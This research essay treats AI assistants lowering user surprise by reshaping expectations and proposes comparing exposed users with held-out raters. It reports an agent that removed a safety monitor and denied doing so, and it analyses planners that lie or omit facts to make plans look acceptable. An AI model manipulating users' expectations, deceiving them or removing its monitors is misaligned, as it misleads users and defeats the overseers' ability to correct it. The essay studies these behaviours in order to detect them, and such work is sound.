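# Detecting expectation-shaping by comparing exposed users with evaluators never shown the AI's framing

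## Surprise as a test of an AI assistant, and two ways to lower it

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a person's requests. It answers questions and, increasingly, books flights, edits files and sends messages, in chains of steps too long for the user to watch. One way to judge an assistant is to measure how much its actions differ from what its user expected. Developers could also train on that measure, rewarding the assistant whenever its actions don't surprise the user.

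An assistant can earn the reward by choosing actions that the user already finds likely, which designers of robot planners call explicable planning. It can also keep the same action and lower surprise by first changing what the user expects, which is expectation-shaping. For example, if the assistant first tells the user that seasoned travellers never pay extra for a refundable room, a non-refundable booking no longer comes as a shock.

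In both cases the user reports no surprise, so the user's report can't distinguish them. An evaluator has to find out what the user would have expected if the assistant had said nothing, and the simplest way is to show the same action to people who never saw the assistant's message. Medical researchers have long done something similar to guard against observer bias, which occurs when knowing a patient's treatment influences how someone rates the patient's progress.

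### Why want an unsurprising assistant

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its builder to do several things, including find and correct mistakes in the system, keep effective control of resources, and stay informed about the system's behaviour so as to "avoid unpleasant surprises". Surprises matter because people can correct only what they foresee or notice, and an action far outside anything they had in mind may be over before they notice it. The list mentions only unpleasant surprises, and people don't need protection from pleasant ones, such as a better room at the same price.

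OpenAI has turned a similar wish into instructions in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. To prevent "costly misunderstandings or surprises", the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) required an assistant with a long task to work within a "scope of autonomy" that both it and the user understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or touch, and when it must stop and ask. Even within that scope, the assistant was to keep down the chance of "bad surprises", by which OpenAI meant unexpected and lasting bad outcomes from actions the user may not have meant to allow. In one example, a user asks for an email clean-up. OpenAI disapproves of a reply that just starts deleting. It approves of one that proposes to archive old promotions instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

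The concern has outlasted that version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists "reducing bad surprises" among the considerations a model should weigh against finishing the task quickly, and predicts that trust in more autonomous systems will depend partly on avoiding them. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. OpenAI kept the section on side effects but moved it from the root level, which no user can override, to the user level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the move but accepts that it may change little in practice. Because users can now waive the protection, researchers studying expectation-shaping have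 more reason to check whether users were willing to waive it before the assistant started talking.

Today's models don't reliably behave this way. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI concedes that they "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, according to the same article, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the preceding six months. So developers already treat unexpected behavior as a warning sign, but they mostly do so informally, and a criterion that someone might train on has to be quantified.

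### Surprise in bits

Take a request much like one in the 2025 Spec: a user asks an assistant to book a hotel near Canary Wharf in London for a business trip. The user has some idea of what will happen. A credence is the probability a person assigns to something, and this user spreads credences over the strategies open to the assistant:

- a refundable room in the area, 3/4
- a non-refundable room in the area, 1/8
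- a cheaper hotel across the city, 1/16
- anything else, 1/16

They add up to one. Write q for the whole set of credences and q(a) for the credence in action a. The surprise of a, in bits, is then

S(a,q) = −log₂ q(a).

An action to which the user gave probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so 1/4 carries 2 bits. Under the surprise-avoidance criterion, the assistant should keep S low, measured only against the user's own expectations.

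The logarithm is useful because it lets surprise be added up over the steps of a task. Suppose the assistant books the non-refundable room, to which the user gave probability 1/8, and then charges a personal card, to which the user would have given 1/4 once the room was booked. The first step has 3 bits of surprise and the second has 2. Their sum is 5 bits, which is also the surprise of the two steps together, since their joint probability is 1/32. If an agent takes forty steps, an evaluator can therefore see which of them the surprise came from.

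Surprise depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Any action becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail: this user gave 1/8 to a non-refundable room, and would give far less to a non-refundable room on the ninth floor with a view of the car park. An evaluator who wants to compare people's credences must therefore give them all the same list of possible actions. If a respondent gives an action a credence of zero and it then happens, the surprise is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Evaluators can prevent this by setting a floor on credences, say one in a thousand (about 10 bits of surprise), provided they set it before they look at the answers.

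Nobody should aim for zero surprise either. Suppose the user's credences are exactly right, so that over many such requests the assistant picks the refundable room three times in four, and each of the other options as often as the user expects. The average surprise is still about 1.2 bits. It is zero only if the assistant always does the same thing and the user knows it.

### Expecting an action and accepting it

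A traveller who has learned that a booking assistant always adds insurance may assign a probability of 0.95 to its doing so again. The surprise when it does is less than a tenth of a bit, but the traveller may still resent it every time. In the email case, the offer to archive instead of delete is probably surprising but welcome, since few people who ask for deletion expect it and most would be glad of it.

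An evaluator has to ask separately whether a person expected an action and whether they find it acceptable. Christiano, writing about agents that act on their overseer's approval, words the question about acceptance as "how happy would you be if I did a?" The matching question about expectation is how likely the person thinks it is that the assistant will do a. OpenAI's "bad surprise" is an outcome that is both unexpected and negative. A criterion based on surprise alone ignores whether the outcome is negative, so an assistant well known for carelessness would pass it.

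Christiano was optimistic about the approval question. He argued that if an agent is considering an action precisely because it is manipulative, it shouldn't be hard to predict that the overseer will object. Judging from a description of a plan whether somebody is being misled is far easier than devising the deception. That seems right to me for people who read the description without prior exposure to the AI's framing. Christiano sets aside whether the predictor stays reliable outside the conditions of its training.

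The argument holds for an overseer who has not yet heard the agent's account of the plan, because hearing it changes the overseer's expectations and perhaps their standards.

In passages of the current Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also tells the model not to treat a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

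### Splitting a fall in surprise

Framing is everything the assistant says or shows, apart from the action itself, that may change what the user expects or accepts. Suppose that before being rewarded for low surprise, the assistant would have booked the cheaper hotel across the city (the original action, a0). Under the reward, it first sends the user a message praising non-refundable rates, then books the non-refundable room near Canary Wharf instead (a1). Let q0 be the baseline expectation, which is what the user expected or would have expected without the framing, and let q1 be what the user expects after reading it.

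Surprise has fallen by S(a0,q0) − S(a1,q1). Subtract S(a1,q0) from that and add it back, and the fall comes apart into two brackets:

S(a0,q0) − S(a1,q1) = [S(a0,q0) − S(a1,q0)] + [S(a1,q0) − S(a1,q1)].

The left-hand bracket is the action part, since only the action changes and the expectations stay at the baseline. In the right-hand bracket, the expectation part, only the expectations change.

The algebra is trivial, and the only difficulty is estimating S(a1,q0), the surprise that the chosen action would have caused in a user who had never seen the message. Exposed users, who saw the framing before judging the action, can no longer supply this value. Held-out raters can estimate it because they judge the same action without having seen the framing.

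Suppose the original action had probability 1/16, or 4 bits of surprise. Held-out raters give the chosen action a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits, and exposed users give it 1/2, or 1 bit. Surprise has fallen by 3 bits in total, 1 from a better action and 2 from changed expectations. A developer who looked only at the exposed users would credit the assistant with a 3-bit improvement.

The expectation part equals the logarithm of q1(a1)/q0(a1), here log₂ 4 = 2. It doesn't involve a0, so an evaluator can measure the effect of the framing without knowing what the assistant would otherwise have done, which is often guesswork.

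The split depends on whether the action or the expectations are changed first. The version above changes the action first. Changing the expectations first requires S(a0,q1), the surprise that the original action would have caused in a user who had read the message. If the message lowered the user's probability for the hotel across the city from 1/16 to 1/32, S(a0,q1) is 5 bits. The expectation part is then 4 − 5 = −1 bit and the action part is 5 − 1 = 4 bits. The total is still 3 bits, but the message, which had looked like the main cause of the fall in surprise, now seems to have raised surprise by 1 bit.

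Both calculations are correct. The two orders agree only when the framing multiplies the probabilities of both actions by the same factor, which a message that promotes one option at the expense of another will not do. Averaging the two results gives 2.5 bits for the action and 0.5 for expectations, but it is hard to say what these averages measure. Changing the action first is better for detecting expectation-shaping, because the expectation part then measures how much more surprising the assistant's actual action would have been without the framing.

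### Information, and what the assistant added to it

True information also lowers surprise, so two bits of changed expectation are not in themselves evidence of wrongdoing. If refundable rooms cost 40% more on those nights, a user who learns this will reasonably think a non-refundable booking more likely. OpenAI's 2025 Spec calls for changing expectations in this way in some cases. In the approved reply to its London example, the assistant lists the flights, hotel, transfers and a $4,000 budget, and asks for corrections before booking anything. A good assistant should send a message like that, even though it lowers surprise by changing expectations.

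A further group of people helps to separate the cases. Its members are also held-out raters, but they receive a neutral briefing, meaning the relevant facts from a source other than the assistant. In the hotel case the employer's travel desk could send them the room rates and cancellation terms. Suppose they then give the non-refundable room 1/4. The full set of credences might look like this:

| Strategy | No briefing | Neutral briefing | Assistant's message |
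|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable room in the area | 3/4 | 5/8 | 7/16 |
| Non-refundable room in the area (chosen) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Cheaper hotel across the city (original) | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/32 (5 bits) |
| Anything else | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

The facts alone lowered the surprise of the chosen action from 3 bits to 2, and the assistant's message lowered it from 2 bits to 1. So the expectation part divides into 1 bit of information and 1 bit of framing. The framing consists of the emphasis, the choice of comparisons, the remark about seasoned travellers, and any trust the user places in the assistant as a source.

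Either share can be negative, and negative values are worth looking for. Suppose the travel desk also mentions that the client has twice moved the meeting. Raters who know this might give a non-refundable booking a lower probability than before, 1/16, which is 4 bits of surprise. The information share is then 3 − 4 = −1 bit and the framing share is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. An assistant that left out an awkward fact would produce this pattern, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

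The result depends on the briefing. If its writer omits a relevant fact that the assistant mentioned, that fact's effect is counted in the framing share, and an honest assistant looks manipulative. If the writer reuses the assistant's summary, the briefing carries the same framing and the share falls towards zero. There may be no perfectly neutral selection of facts, but an evaluator can publish the briefing for others to criticize, or commission two briefings from people who disagree and see how much the result changes.

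Some framing makes an action easier to accept without making it more expected. The division doesn't detect this either, because credences measure only expectation. To detect it, researchers can also ask all three groups the approval question and compare the answers in the same way.

### Where the baseline comes from

Held-out raters can provide a baseline, but because they are other people, they can only show what similar users would have expected on average, not what this particular user expected. Earlier answers from the same user avoid this problem, if someone collected them before the assistant spoke. But the user may have learned something relevant in the meantime, such as hotel prices from a colleague. A third option is a simulated user, a model that predicts what a person would expect or choose under an exposure that person did not have. It is inexpensive and can be queried repeatedly,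 but its predictions are only as good as the data behind them. An assistant trained against any of these three baselines may also learn to game it.

When the baseline comes from other people, the evaluator has to choose at random who sees the assistant's message. Suppose the message has no effect, but the evaluator uses people who chose to use the assistant as the exposed users and people who didn't as the held-out raters. Those who chose it may be frequent travellers who book non-refundable rooms themselves and would have given a probability of 1/2 without the message. The others say 1/8. The comparison then shows an expectation part of 2 bits, all of which comes from differences between the groups. Such differences can also hide the effect of framing that worked.

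Random assignment removes this problem because what people see no longer depends on what they already expect. The evaluator recruits one pool of people and randomly assigns each person to the assistant's message, the neutral briefing or no briefing. Before anyone reads anything, the groups differ only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. The evaluator then tests everyone on the same recorded action, with the same wording and list of alternatives, and collects their credences before revealing which alternative the assistant chose. People who skim or ignore the message stay in their assigned group, because dropping them would bring back self-selection.

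The figure to compare is the mean of the raters' individual surprises, because the criterion concerns each user's own surprise. If one rater assigns the action a probability of 1/2 and another assigns it 1/32, their surprises are 1 bit and 5 bits, with a mean of 3 bits. Averaging the probabilities first gives 17/64, or about 1.9 bits. In this example, an evaluator who used one method for the exposed users and the other for the held-out raters could overstate or understate expectation-shaping by about one bit.

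## A robot planner that can meet expectations or change them

Evaluators usually have to ask people for their baseline expectations. In robot planning, evaluators can also calculate those expectations, because researchers describe the user's beliefs about the robot in the same formal language as the robot's own plans. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) used both descriptions to build a planner that can do what its user expects or change those expectations, and that weighs the two options in a single formula.

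### Two models of one robot

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It works from a model that lists the starting facts, the goal and the available actions. For each action, the model gives the cost, the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. R is the robot's model, and H is the human's model of the robot, meaning what the user believes about the robot's surroundings, goal and abilities.

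The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan can't run or doesn't reach the goal in that model. Subtracting the cost of the cheapest plan in the same model, C*(M), gives the gap:

G(π, M) = C(π, M) − C*(M).

A plan with a gap of zero in R is the best the robot can do. A plan with a gap of zero in H is the best as far as the user can tell, and the framework treats it as what the user expects. An explicable plan is one the robot can carry out and has a small or zero gap in H.

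The robot can also keep its own best plan and edit H. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple. To a user who doesn't know this, the tucking looks like a wasted step. A single edit, "moving requires a tucked arm", makes the robot's plan the best one in the user's model too. An explanation in this framework is a set of such edits. The shortest set that makes the robot's plan best in the user's model is called a minimally complete explanation. Here it leaves out the crouching, because the user can accept the plan without knowing about it.

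### The MEGA objective

The 2017 planner is called MEGA, for Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm. It chooses a plan π and a set of edits E together, so as to minimise

|E| + α × G(π, R), subject to G(π, H + E) = 0.

|E| is the number of edits, and H + E is the user's model after those edits. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the user must end up believing it is the best one available. The designer sets α, the number of edits the robot will make to save one unit of cost.

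With α = 0, the planner ignores extra cost and picks the plan that needs the shortest explanation. This is the most explicable plan, though it may still need an edit or two, since the plan the user has in mind may be impossible. With a large α, the planner picks the robot's own lowest-cost plan and the shortest explanation for it. If costs are whole numbers, any α above the number of differences between R and H is large enough, because one unit of extra cost then outweighs the longest possible explanation.

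The algorithm starts from H and makes one edit at a time, solving a new planning problem after each. It keeps the best score so far and stops when it reaches a model whose best plan is also the robot's best. The search is slow, and one bartending problem with ten differences between the models took more than an hour and a half.

### A blocked corridor and two new passages

In the paper's main example, a robot enters a damaged building to photograph a location while a human commander follows from outside with a map drawn before the disaster. The commander expects a direct route, red in the paper's drawing, but rubble now blocks it between points P1 and P8. Two routes remain:

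- The blue route goes through a corridor that the robot must first clear of rubble, which is costly. The robot has to explain only that P1–P8 is blocked.
- The green route is the robot's cheapest. It uses the passages P6–P7 and P7–P5, which opened when walls collapsed, so the robot has to explain both of them as well as the blockage.

For small α the planner takes the blue route with one edit, and for larger α it takes the green route with three. Suppose the red route would cost 4 on the old map, and the blue and green routes cost the robot 9 and 5. The blue route then scores 1 + 4α and the green route scores 3, so the planner switches at α = 0.5.

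In both cases the commander ends up with a gap of zero. A held-out rater would judge the same route using the unedited map, where the gap is G(π, H). Another useful comparison would be a rater given a neutral briefing, which here could be a complete, up-to-date map from a surveyor.

| Route | Gap on the old map | Gap after the robot's edits | Gap on the complete new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, one edit | 5 | 0 | 4 |
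| Green, three edits | infinite | 0 | 0 |

Raters with the surveyor's map agree with the commander that the green route is best, so all of the change came from information. On the old map, that route runs through solid walls and its cost is infinite. An evaluator who compared the commander only with raters holding the old map would therefore find an enormous expectation part, and might accuse the robot of making excuses for its plan.

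The blue route is the suspicious one, although it looks like the more obedient choice, with a gap of only 5 on the old map and a single true sentence of explanation. Raters with the complete map would object that its plan cost is 4 higher than necessary, but the commander doesn't object because the robot never mentioned the new passages.

These gaps are in units of cost, and converting them to bits requires an assumption about how people distribute their credences. Suppose a rater considers only these three routes and halves the credence for each extra unit of cost. The blue route then has about 5 bits of surprise on the old map, none after the robot's edit, and 4.1 on the complete map. So about 1 bit of the fall is due to information and about 4 bits are due to framing, all of it by omission. For the green route, a minimum credence of one in a thousand replaces the infinite surprise with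 10 bits, and the robot's edits and the complete map each reduce that to 0.1 bits.

The last column of the table is G(π, R), the quantity that α multiplies in the objective, so the objective already penalizes whatever a fully informed commander would object to, unless α is zero. This is reassuring only if the robot's model is accurate and its costs match what people care about. If the model omits the danger of disturbing rubble near a trapped victim, for example, G(π, R) omits it too, and only an outside briefing could reveal the danger.

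There are still decent reasons to prefer the blue route. Chakraborti and colleagues had in mind robots with little bandwidth and commanders who already have too much to attend to. In that setting, sending two fewer messages might justify clearing some rubble.

### Twenty-seven commanders

The team also tested the trade-off on people. Twenty-seven participants played the commander in a mock rescue, each with twelve maps that might differ from the robot's. For each map, they saw a plan and had to judge whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also give up 5 points for an explanation, or skip the map without losing any. The experimenters told them they would lose 400 points for approving a plan that couldn't be carried out, but never showed them such a plan.

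Averaged over the plans used in the study, the trade-off for the robot was as follows.

| Plan | Edits to explain | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable plan | none | 16 |

Moving from the robot's best plan to the balanced one raises the plan cost by 2 units per edit saved, and moving on to the explicable plan saves the last edit but adds another 7.5 units. In a problem with exactly these averages, the planner would choose the explicable plan for α below about 0.13, the balanced plan for α between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best plan for α above 0.5. These thresholds are only a rough guide because the averages come from different sets of maps.

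Participants asked for explanations about equally often for balanced plans and for the robot's best plans, which makes sense because both look suboptimal on the commander's map. They asked less often about explicable plans, but still about a third of the time, even though those plans were optimal on the map they saw. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to people being unable to reliably find the best route by eye.

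That third is the study's most useful result for anyone using this framework to measure surprise. Participants decided whether to ask before they saw any explanation for that map, so their requests are close to a held-out judgement. The framework's calculated gap was zero, yet a fair number of people were unsure. The figure comes from only 40 showings of explicable plans, and a request for an explanation may reflect participants' doubt about their own arithmetic more than surprise at the robot. Still, an evaluator who wants to know what people expected should ask them as well as compute it.

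The participants weren't strictly held out, either. Most of the 27 strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study, according to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title as the original paper. A participant on the twelfth map may accept an odd route because the robot explained the previous eleven well. A cleaner design would give the maps to a separate group with no explanation button.

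In an experiment from the same follow-up, people did the explaining. Participants saw the true map, the robot's plan and a teammate's faulty map, and marked corrections on the faulty map. Left to themselves, they mostly corrected every difference. When the experimenters asked for as little information as possible, most switched to minimally complete explanations, which left some differences uncorrected.

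### False and selective explanations

The argument so far assumes that the planner knows H. Chakraborti and colleagues grant that a robot would have to learn H in practice, but they treat it as known so they can concentrate on explanations. If the planner's version of H is wrong, every gap computed from it is also wrong, and the robot may explain things the user already knew while omitting what puzzled them.

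The other is that the robot tells the truth. Model reconciliation allows only edits that agree with R. Nothing else in the objective discourages lying, because it counts edits regardless of their content, so a lie scores better than the truth if it takes fewer edits. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a rescuer asked by a teammate to explain a winding route. The honest answer lists several piles of rubble, but the rescuer could justify the same route in one sentence by falsely saying that a particular door is blocked.

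Comparing gaps wouldn't detect this lie. The winding route really is the best one, so a teammate who heard the lie and a rater with the complete map would both approve of the route, and the framing share would be zero. The evaluator would find a difference only by also asking them about the door. This matters because the deceived teammate may later avoid a door that was open.

In the paper's online study, 147 people considered this case and others. Some imagined dealing with a human teammate, some judged a robot's conduct towards a human, and some imagined having a robot teammate. One case was "belief shaping", in which a rescuer falsely reports an area as searched so that the teammate will go elsewhere. Participants split into two camps on it, and their opinions hardly moved when they learned that the teammate would find out. They were more tolerant of the white lie about the door, which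 about 60% favoured when a robot was deceived. But in the groups where the teammate was human, that support vanished when participants learned that the teammate would find out. Answers to a hypothetical on a five-point scale are weak evidence of how commanders would react to a real lie, but they suggest that many people approve of the deception only if it stays hidden, which is a poor basis for calling it acceptable.

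Selective explanations are harder to judge. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) concede that minimal explanations may amount to lies by omission, insofar as they rely on the user's false beliefs to stay short. The blue route is an example. The book also gives a more general objective that lets the designer penalize remaining inexplicability instead of ruling it out. But the planner still calculates that penalty using the user's model after the explanation, so it measures its success only on the exposed user.

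A planner that learns from users' reactions, without an explicit model of them, might not even be constrained to give true explanations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, warn that its explanations may stop being true and become "whatever users find to be satisfying".

### Planning with language models

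Much of the recent work changes the explanation but not the plan. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) presents COMPASS, which uses a language model to adapt the explanation of a finished plan to the user's cognitive state and feedback. Because the plan is already fixed, the action part is zero by design, and an evaluator of such a system needs a neutral briefing above all.

The robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) keeps a list of the actions a user would expect after each action. When its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it to the list. This sensibly avoids repeating explanations, but the robot records the action as expected without checking whether the user was convinced. Anyone who wanted to measure expectation-shaping later would need a copy of the original list.

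Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that the robot is right. Their design uses a language model to identify, from the conversation, whether the human or the robot is missing a fact, and either can be corrected. They propose an experiment about hosting a dinner party that would measure how closely the human's and robot's mental models agree and, separately, how accurate the human's model is. Measuring these separately is valuable because a persuasive robot with a wrong model would increase agreement while making the human's beliefs less accurate.

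An assistant can also learn what its user wants from what the user expects. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) imagine a bank's chatbot that is told to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The customer is surprised because they had a goal they never stated. If the chatbot had talked them out of their expectation beforehand, it would have removed the best clue to that goal.

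Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can use this clue. They gave several open-weight models the human's and the robot's planning models, along with the plan the human expected, and asked for the human's full set of goals. The best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, named 88% of the individual goals on problems about planetary rovers but got the whole set right only 52% of the time. On satellite problems, it got the whole set right 12% of the time. None of the models asked a question first, but the prompt requested an immediate answer. When the researchers told the models to ask questions, with another language model playing the user, results improved greatly in some of the five domains. These models are fairly small, and the strongest current ones may well do better.

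## A scheduling assistant whose users were told what to expect

The simplest way to study expectation-shaping is to keep an assistant's behaviour fixed and vary only what people see before they use it. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) did this in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* with an email assistant that made many mistakes. They hoped that people who knew about the mistakes in advance would mind them less. People did mind them less with one of the assistant's two versions, after looking at the introductory material for about 15 seconds.

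### An assistant that was right half the time

The assistant runs in a copy of Microsoft Outlook's inbox. It highlights sentences that look like requests for a meeting, and clicking the highlight opens a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. When the assistant misses a request, the user has to spot it and enter the date and time by hand.

In pretests, people expected the assistant to work about 75% of the time. The researchers wanted it to disappoint them, so they set its accuracy at 50%, which meant it classified ten of the 20 emails in the main task correctly. Its mistakes were false positives (highlights on emails that didn't ask for a meeting) and false negatives (meeting requests it missed). The high-precision version mostly avoided false positives, and the high-recall version mostly avoided false negatives.

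| Emails in the main task | High-precision version | High-recall version |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests found | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False positives | 2 | 8 |
| False negatives | 8 | 2 |
| Share of real requests found | 5 of 13 (38%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

These counts imply that users of the two versions didn't handle the same set of emails. Users of the high-precision version had 13 meetings to arrange, eight of them without help, while users of the high-recall version had seven, two of them without help. This makes the versions harder to compare, but it doesn't affect comparisons between people who used the same one.

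The researchers designed three short displays to prepare users:

- An accuracy indicator, which is a half-filled gauge with "50%" written on it.
- A set of four example sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, including one request that it arguably gets wrong.
- A slider for choosing between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false ones.

### Effects on expectations and acceptance

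In the first study, 150 people tried a four-email demonstration and then answered "How well do you expect the Scheduling Assistant to work?" on a scale from 0% (it never correctly detects meetings) to 100% (it always does). Each person then saw the gauge, the examples or some combination of displays, and rated how well they felt the assistant worked. The researchers dropped 34 people who failed an attention check.

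People who saw the gauge gave an average rating of 68%, compared with 79% for those who didn't, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Even people who had just read "50%" expected 18 points more. Everyone who didn't see the gauge saw the examples, and their average rose from 74% to 79%. The rise is small and may be due to chance, but the researchers had meant the examples to convey, among other things, that the assistant makes mistakes. The examples did raise people's sense that they understood the assistant, from 5.4 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The slider raised their sense of control from 4.7 to 5.6.

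The second study had 400 participants, of whom 325 passed the attention checks. They answered questions about expected accuracy and acceptance, saw one display, several or none, and then worked through the 20 emails with one version of the assistant. Afterwards they rated its accuracy, their satisfaction and their acceptance. Acceptance was the average of five seven-point items on whether they would use the assistant, whether they would recommend it, and whether they found it helpful, good for their productivity and not annoying.

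The groups that saw several displays began with different levels of acceptance from the others, so the researchers left them out and compared people who saw one display with people who saw none.

| | No display | One display |
|---|---|---|
| High precision: acceptance before use | 5.38 | 5.52 |
| High precision: acceptance after use | 4.56 | 5.23 |
| High precision: satisfaction after use | 3.86 | 4.43 |
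| High recall: acceptance before use | 6.07 | 5.66 |
| High recall: acceptance after use | 6.02 | 5.57 |
| High recall: satisfaction after use | 5.85 | 5.52 |

With the high-precision version, the displays left acceptance 0.67 points higher than it would have been without them, or about half a standard deviation. Acceptance still fell in both groups, by 0.8 points without a display and 0.3 with one. The gain in satisfaction was about a third of a standard deviation and borderline significant. With the high-recall version, none of the differences was significant.

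The assistant treated the same emails the same way whether or not its user had seen a display. In the terms used for the hotel booking, the action part is zero by design, and the users who saw no display are the held-out raters.

The evidence is weaker than 400 participants might suggest. With both versions combined, a single display made no significant difference (5.40 against 5.25), and the effect appeared only when the researchers analyzed each version separately. The high-precision version had only 23 participants without a display. The researchers also didn't report a test of whether the effect differed between the versions, which is a stricter standard than finding an effect in one version and not in the other.

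The slider did best of the three displays. Among the 18 people who saw it before using the high-precision version, acceptance fell by only 0.17 points. But the experimenters had assigned the version of the assistant that each person used, so the slider apparently controlled nothing. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted an alternative to the deception common in marketing experiments, but their most successful display seems to have worked by giving people a false belief.

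### Satisfaction as a gap

The study rests on the expectation confirmation model, which the information-systems researcher Anol Bhattacherjee set out in 2001. According to this model, people's satisfaction with a product depends on the difference between what they experienced and what they had expected. If E is the performance a user expects and P is the performance the user perceives afterwards, the difference is

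D = P − E.

A negative D means disappointment, which lowers satisfaction and makes people less willing to keep using the product.

Preparation helped only with the high-precision version, because users of the high-recall version had little disappointment for a display to prevent. On average, users of the high-precision version expected 75% and afterwards rated the assistant at 58%, so D was about −17 points. Users of the high-recall version expected 76% and rated it at 71%, so D was only −5 points.

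The two versions were equally accurate, and the researchers had predicted that people would prefer the high-precision one. They suggest that people preferred the other version because its mistakes were easier to recover from. A user can ignore a false highlight, but after a missed request they have to read more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand. The extra meetings in the high-precision emails probably added to this work.

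In the model, lowering E by ten points raises satisfaction as much as raising P by ten points. Developers can therefore get the same gain by improving the assistant or by describing it less favorably. In the second study, however, nobody answered the expectation question between seeing a display and starting work, so the researchers had to infer from the first study how far expectations had dropped among the people whose acceptance they measured.

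### One system under several descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* that describing a product as mediocre can backfire, although it would help if satisfaction depended only on the gap. They had 162 people each read a web page about one of six GPT and Claude language models and then use that model. The page described the model accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those who had read the unflattering one.

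Participants then worked with the AI on an image, a job application and some funny acronyms. Those with low expectations raised their opinion of it and those with high expectations lowered theirs, as the gap model predicts. But people who had read that the AI was weak still thought less of it at the end than the other group did.

Psychologists distinguish contrast, where people judge a product by its distance from what they expected, from assimilation, where their judgement is pulled towards the expectation. A low expectation therefore helps a product under contrast but hurts it under assimilation. The scheduling assistant seems to have produced mainly contrast, perhaps because users can hardly overlook a missed request that they then have to add to the calendar by hand, whereas the quality of an acronym is much more a matter of opinion. That explanation is only a guess, but evaluators can't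 assume that lower expectations will raise acceptance, and should measure both expectations and acceptance.

Morabito and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the finished work. The scores depended on which model people had actually used, and the description made no significant difference. Changes in people's opinion of the model correlated with whether it had met their expectations (about 0.5) and hardly at all with the scores (−0.01 and 0.11 on two scales). The researchers conclude that users rate the description rather than the product. That is a bit strong, because GPT-5's scores are a noisy measure of quality and will correlate weakly with almost anything. They correlated at only 0.3 with the scores of human raters, who agreed no better among themselves.

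In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), people who used a chatbot with a three-star rating were less satisfied than people who used one with five stars, even though both chatbots ran on GPT-4o mini. The participants picked their own chatbot after seeing that the three-star one used less energy. People who choose to save energy may also be harder to please, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the label.

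Descriptions of an AI's motives can also affect how much people trust it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues told people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. When the chatbot was built on GPT-3, an early large language model, average trust was 5.1 out of 7 among people told it was caring, 4.6 among those told it had no motives and 3.8 among those told it was manipulative, according to the paper's supplement. Trust in ELIZA, a much simpler, rule-based chatbot, was about 1.9 whatever people had been told.

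However, the GPT-3 groups may not have been judging the same behaviour. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who believe an AI is caring become more positive towards it, and that the AI then becomes more positive in return. If so, the action part accounts for some of the difference in trust. The lack of any effect with ELIZA fits this explanation, but its ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that they had little room to fall.

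To settle this, held-out raters could read the conversations without knowing what anyone had said about the chatbot's motives. If they found the "caring" conversations warmer, the chatbot's behaviour had changed. Any further difference in the users' own ratings would come from their expectations. Kocielnik and colleagues didn't need this step because nothing their users typed could change which sentences the assistant highlighted.

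People don't always believe what they read about an AI, either. According to MIT News, fewer than half of those told that the chatbot was manipulative came to think so. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) found a similar resistance using a sham AI in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. Their 64 participants had to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen. For half of the trials, an AI was supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress levels. Some participants had read that the AI improved performance, and others that it was "unreliable" and made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with it.

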